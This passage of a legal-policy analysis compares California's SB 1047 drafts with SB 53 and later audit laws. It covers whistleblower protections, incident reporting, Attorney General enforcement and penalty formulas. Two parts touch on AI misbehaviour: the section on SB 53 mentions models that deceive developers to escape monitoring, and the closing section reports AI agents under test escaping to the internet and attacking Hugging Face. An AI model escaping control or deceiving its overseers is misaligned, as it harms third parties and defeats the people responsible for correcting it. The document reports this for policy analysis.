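In June, the Assembly moved closer to what the Senate staff had asked for. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) sets out amendments requiring developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The amendments would also let the division adjust the compute threshold.

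The Assembly staff noticed that this would let one office decide both which companies the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. So they moved the Frontier Model Division to the Government Operations Agency and placed it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community.

The California Legislature's final text, passed on August 28 and 29, removed the division and required developers to send their incident reports and compliance statements to the Attorney General instead. It also expanded the board to nine members, including experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The board's main job was to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations, which would update the compute threshold and set rules for auditors.

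Audits were due every year from 2026, two years earlier than in the June draft. The auditor would examine the developer's compliance and internal controls. The developer had to publish a redacted report and give the Attorney General the full version on request. A developer no longer needed a certificate before release, so an audit might find a violation only after the public had started using the model.

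The staff had wanted a stronger division and a stronger Attorney General. The final bill gave the Attorney General much more information but removed the division that was supposed to help interpret it. The bill followed Min's advice to ask less of the state, which made private auditors more important.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal things that a company leaves out of its reports and hides from its auditor. Section 22607 of the April text barred developers from preventing employees from giving information to the Attorney General, or retaliating against those who did. These protections applied if the employee had "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer was violating section 22603, which contained the main safety duties. Developers had to tell everyone working on covered models about these rights, and the Attorney General could publish a complaint or a summary if that served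 the public interest.

The discussion in the Senate analysis covers the bill's whistleblower section in one sentence, without questioning it or examining what it added to existing law. The section relied on Labor Code section 1102.5, which already protects employees who report suspected violations of law to certain bodies. If SB 1047 had taken effect, breaking section 22603 would have been such a violation, so section 1102.5 would probably have protected many of the same reports even without the new section. The clearest additions were the notice to staff and the Attorney General's power to publish complaints. The April text did not require the Attorney General to remove confidential or dangerous details before publishing.

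Section 22607 of the April text protected only employees who reported to the Attorney General. It did not extend the word "employee" to contractors, even though developers had to make sure that contractors followed the protocol. The section would therefore not have protected a contractor who reported that a developer had skipped a test in its protocol, or an employee who took the same evidence to a newspaper.

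The hardest case for the bill's whistleblower protections is a danger that breaks no rule. An engineer might discover that a small model, well below the bill's thresholds, was unusually good at designing pathogens. Section 22603 did not apply to such a model, so the protections would not have covered a report to the Attorney General. The gap was narrower for covered models, because an employee who saw an unreasonable risk could often have suspected a violation too.

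These limits drew more attention in June, when current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with the letter, and Wiener agreed to expand the protections.

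The final bill covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, and let people report to the Labor Commissioner as well. It protected reports about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who made a report. Before publishing a complaint, officials had to remove confidential information and details likely to endanger the public.

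SB 53 kept some of this. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, described whistleblower protection as one of the law's main features. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) analyzes the text of September 5, 2025, which lets a "covered employee" report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The table compares how the special protections in each version apply to the three cases.

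| | SB 1047, April | SB 1047, August | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor assessing critical risks | No | Yes | No |
| Employee who goes to the press | No | No | No |
| Employee reporting a danger that breaks no rule | No | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Yes, if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic |

The last entry also applies only to covered employees, whom SB 53 defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work may therefore have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires a suspected violation of law. The definition seems too narrow, since people outside the safety team may be the first to see a problem.

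### Reports and audits since SB 53

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they have 15 days to report, five times as long as under SB 1047. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

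The definition of an incident has changed more than the deadline. Under the April text, a developer would have had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours, even if no one had used them yet, unless the model had a positive safety determination. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", and by then an early warning has lost much of its value. SB 53 still has one category that applies before any injury, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

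Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The committee's summary of SB 53 lists no duty for cloud operators to check their customers. An earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but the Legislature dropped that requirement. Developers must instead describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

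California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that the governor presented them as the nation's first such standards. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A California Senate statement describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, effective January 1, under which independent verification organizations assess AI systems. The Government Operations Agency will direct the framework, whereas an earlier draft analyzed by the California Assembly would have created a new standards commission.

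The statement quotes SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, saying that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks, much as Wiener had argued in 2024. The two laws address part of the problem the Senate staff raised, since an audit is of little use if nobody knows whether the auditor is competent or independent. The Future of Life Institute had asked for mandatory audits, but SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

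## How the Attorney General could enforce the bill

Under Section 22606 of SB 1047, only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching the bill's safety duties. The Frontier Model Division could advise on possible violations, and employees could report them.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that the Attorney General "is authorized" to sue. But the California Legislature's April 8 text required the Attorney General to sue ("shall commence a civil action") if they had reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the bill. The April amendments appear not to have changed this section, so the March version that the staff were describing almost certainly used "shall" too.

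Read literally, that word required the Attorney General to sue, even if a developer had only sent the state its revised safety protocol one day late and a warning letter would have been enough. Wiener probably didn't intend this, since he told the committee that the Attorney General "can sue you".

### What a court could order

The bill's "preventive relief" covered injunctions, restraining orders, and orders to delete a model and its weights. Deletion is the harshest remedy because the developer loses everything it paid to train the model. It would achieve little if others already had copies of the weights. A court could grant preventive relief only "in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". This condition refers to "harm" rather than "critical harm", so a much smaller injury or loss could have met it.

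A separate paragraph of the bill let the court grant any other appropriate relief, including damages to "persons aggrieved" and a full shutdown of the model. That paragraph did not require harm or imminent risk.

The staff's summary applies the harm condition to damages and shutdown as well as to preventive relief. Their later discussion limits the condition to preventive relief, as the bill did, but does not mention damages or shutdown. A legislator who read both passages would not learn that a court could shut down a model before it hurt or endangered anyone.

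The mistake hardly matters for damages, since a person with no loss has nothing to claim, but it matters more for shutdown orders. Suppose a developer skipped the required tests on a model that thousands of businesses were using, and no harm had yet occurred. Under the text, a court could have ordered the model shut down but could not have issued a milder injunction requiring the developer to run the tests. The developer would surely have argued that a shutdown order is effectively an injunction and needs the same proof of danger. A judge might well have agreed, but the bill did not settle the question.

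The damages provision would have helped victims who could not afford to sue a large company themselves. It did not specify how the Attorney General should divide an award among them, or whether a payment would reduce what a victim could win in a separate negligence case.

### Penalties tied to the cost of the model

The Attorney General could also seek civil penalties, which would go to the state. The penalty could be at most 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. A company that spent $100 million on computing and data and another $60 million on salaries would face at most $10 million for its first violation and $30 million for the next.

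The bill did not define a "subsequent" violation. If a court found three violations in one lawsuit and counted two of them as subsequent, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first and $30 million for each of the other two, or $70 million in total. If a subsequent violation had to come after an earlier judgment, the maximum would be $10 million for each of the three, or $30 million in total.

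The cost of a model is a poor guide to how much damage it can do, although tying the penalty to cost avoids a fixed fine that would ruin a small developer but might mean nothing to a large one. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after two years the performance test would have covered a model that cost about $2.8 million and was as capable as the $100 million one. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $280,000. Even the $10 million maximum for the more expensive model is only 2 percent of the damage a cyberattack had to cause to count as a critical harm.

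The formula also left a model's cost open to dispute. A company that rents its chips can produce an invoice, but one that owns them has to decide how much of their purchase price to assign to a single model. The text did not mention failed training runs. The formula fit cloud operators worst, because they could violate the bill by failing to check a customer's identity but had not developed the model whose cost set the penalty. The staff reported the percentages without commenting on these problems.

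### Joint and several liability

The bill made defendants who shared responsibility for a penalty jointly and severally liable, so the state could collect the whole sum from any one of them. A defendant that pays more than its share can usually try to recover the excess from the others, but it bears the loss if they have no money or cannot be reached.

The staff described the rule without objecting to it, but Umberg, the committee chair, objected. According to CalMatters' transcript, he asked how far down the chain liability should go, and whether a $10 million company should answer for the failure of a $100 billion company that no longer exists. He then imagined a case in which an American company is 1 percent at fault and a foreign one is 99 percent at fault. If the penalty were $10 million, the American company's share would be $100,000, but it could have to pay the full amount.

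Wiener replied that he worried about the opposite case, in which a company that had helped cause great harm escaped liability because a jury held someone overseas 80 percent responsible. He offered to work on "guardrails" to prevent extreme results.

When one defendant in an injury case cannot pay its share of the damages, either another defendant or the victim must bear the loss. It makes sense for a company at fault to pay, because the victim did nothing wrong. California already requires this in part. Under Civil Code section 1431.2, each defendant in an injury case can owe all of the victim's economic losses, but only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering.

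Umberg spoke of "damages" in his example, but the bill's general rule on joint liability covered only penalties. If a company paid only its share of a penalty, the state would bear the shortfall, and no victim would lose compensation. Wiener's argument is therefore weaker for penalties than for the damages that he and Umberg seem to have had in mind.

The bill had a stricter rule for related companies. Normally, a parent company does not owe its subsidiary's debts. A court would have had to ignore that separation, and hold the affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, if two things were true:

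- someone had designed the corporate structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability";
- the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or injunctive relief.

The staff thought the rule was meant to stop "corporate shell games". For example, a large company might set up a subsidiary with almost no assets, have it train a risky model and take all the revenue itself. If the purpose was to leave the state with an empty company to sue, the parent would have to pay. A subsidiary created years earlier for tax reasons would not meet the rule's first condition, an intent to avoid liability, even if it could not pay the penalty. California courts can already choose to look behind a sham company under their "alter ego" doctrine, but the bill would have required them to do so.

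### Good-faith errors

A positive safety determination was a developer's finding that a model had no hazardous capability. If a developer made this finding wrongly but in good faith, the bill treated it as compliant, and so not liable, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until the required safeguards were in place.

Under another part of the same section, however, relying on an "unreasonable" determination did not excuse a developer from its duties. A determination was unreasonable if it was inaccurate because the developer had not taken account of reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. A weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release, or if the federal AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Division or certain bodies they cited had done so.

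The analysis sets the two rules side by side, joined by "however", but proposes no solution. The rules fit together badly when a competitor keeps a relevant discovery secret. Suppose a company certifies in January that the model it plans to train cannot help anyone design a pathogen. In March, a competitor discovers that the standard biology test misses some dangerous knowledge, and tells nobody. The company finishes training in May, learns of the flaw in early June, reports it and shuts the model down.

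The flaw was legally foreseeable from March, even though the company could not have known about it then, because the bill did not require the competitor to publish its discovery. The company's determination was therefore unreasonable, even though the company made it in good faith and it looks like the honest mistake that the bill was meant to forgive.

The two rules can be reconciled, because the forgiveness clause applied only to the subdivision on determinations made before training. It might have protected the company against a suit over its certificate, but not against one over its failure to have safeguards during training. That protection would have been of little use, because the company had left out the safeguards in reliance on the certificate.

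Timing was also a problem. If the company had released the model in July and discovered the flaw in October, the 30 days would have ended in June. Users and outside researchers often find weaknesses that a developer missed, but they can usually do so only after release.

Holding a developer to what its competitors knew would have given it a reason to attend the confidential meetings that the Frontier Model Division was supposed to host, and to ask what others had found. But the competitors would have had no similar reason to answer. A simpler rule would have counted only the weaknesses that a careful developer could have discovered. When Umberg raised the conflict at the hearing, Wiener agreed that "some massaging and harmonization would be helpful".

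### Questions that only the chair raised

Umberg asked what he called "judiciary questions", two of which do not appear in the staff analysis. He asked whether "reasonable cause", the test for bringing a suit, meant probable cause or the lower standard of reasonable suspicion. Both have established meanings in criminal law.

Wiener conceded that the bill did not define "reasonable cause". He explained that the Attorney General normally needs no particular level of evidence to file a civil case, as long as the case is in good faith and not frivolous, and a court later decides whether there was a violation. He had added the term "just to put some sort of threshold", and was willing to define or remove it. Umberg suggested replacing it with a term that the law already defines.

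Neither of them mentioned the word "shall", although it made the choice of threshold more important. When enforcement is mandatory, the threshold determines when the state has to sue, so a low one could have forced the Attorney General to file weak cases. Removing the threshold but keeping "shall" would have made that problem worse.

Umberg also pointed out that the bill did not provide for punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation to punish especially bad conduct. He said they would not be available for a violation of the statute unless the Legislature wrote them in. Wiener said "any appropriate remedy should be allowed" and gave the example of someone who builds a model to shut off the country's water systems. He agreed to work on the issue.

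Punitive damages make more sense for a company that releases its model despite alarming test results than for somebody who wants to cut off the water supply, because damages would probably not deter that person. Civil Code section 3294 allows punitive damages for malice, which includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety.

### What changed in July and August

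The Assembly Judiciary Committee reviewed the bill at the start of July 2024, and the July 3 version addressed several of Umberg's points. It provided that the Attorney General "may" sue and dropped the reasonable-cause test. It also allowed courts to award punitive damages under section 3294. It removed the general rule of joint liability for penalties, under which a company that was 1 percent at fault could have owed the full amount, but kept the rule for affiliated companies.

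The July version still let the Attorney General seek penalties when nobody had been harmed. Anthropic asked Wiener that month to greatly narrow this kind of enforcement, and the August amendments did so. In the final text, the main penalties applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

When a model had caused no harm, the April text allowed penalties but not injunctions, while the final text allowed injunctions but not the main penalties. If a developer had never written a safety protocol and its model had hurt nobody, a judge could have ordered it to write one but probably could not have fined it. That is a sensible way to treat an oversight, but it would have given a cynical developer less reason to comply before the state noticed. The developer might still have had to pay the Attorney General's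 legal costs.

The percentages stayed at 10 and 30, but the final text applied them to the cost of the computing power used in training, at average cloud prices, so it did not matter whether a company owned or rented its chips. For a model trained from scratch, the $100 million cost threshold meant that the maximum penalty for a first violation would always have exceeded $10 million. The bill set separate penalties for cloud operators of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. It also barred developers from using their contracts to pass liability on to customers.

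Removing the safety determination also removed the conflict over good-faith errors. A rival's knowledge could still have been relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care, but it would no longer have been decisive.

### Penalties under SB 53

SB 53 has much lower penalties than SB 1047. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes certain false or misleading statements, or does not follow its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 had lost liability provisions and that technology industry lobbying had weakened it.

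| | SB 1047, April | SB 1047, August | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General has to sue | Yes, with reasonable cause | No | No |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | 10%, then 30%, of non-labor development cost | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | $1 million per violation |
| Main penalties available without harm or imminent threat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Punitive damages | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
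| Joint liability for unrelated companies | For penalties | No special rule | No special rule |

For a company that has just passed SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. However, the state can seek a penalty before any injury occurs, so in that respect SB 53 reaches further than the final SB 1047. It also has a neater rule on honest mistakes. The ban on misleading statements exempts those that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

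The Attorney General does not appear to have announced any enforcement action under SB 53 by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, treats the law as being in the early stages of implementation, with decisions still to be made about how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports.

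### The suit against OpenAI

California has nevertheless sued a frontier developer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the suit on November 16 and accused the company of having "misled and endangered the public" in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

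The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws and does not mention SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is Civil Code section 3494, which lets public officials abate, or end, a public nuisance, traditionally something that endangers a whole community, such as a polluting factory.

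The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were in the framework that SB 53 requires, the same conduct could also violate SB 53. The law's incident rules are less likely to apply, because loss of control over a model generally counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack Bonta describes was on computer systems.

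EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, 80 incidents would come to $200,000. Under SB 1047, a single violation could have cost $10 million. Reaching that amount at $2,500 each would take 4,000 violations, which a court might find if it counted misleading statements to individual users separately.

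The injunction and the abatement order probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines, because they could change how the company tests its models, as preventive relief under SB 1047 could have done. California did not need a special AI law to ask for these orders in its suit, which supports the industry's argument that general law was enough. But Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. SB 1047 would have required it to report the incident to the state within 72 hours of learning of it.
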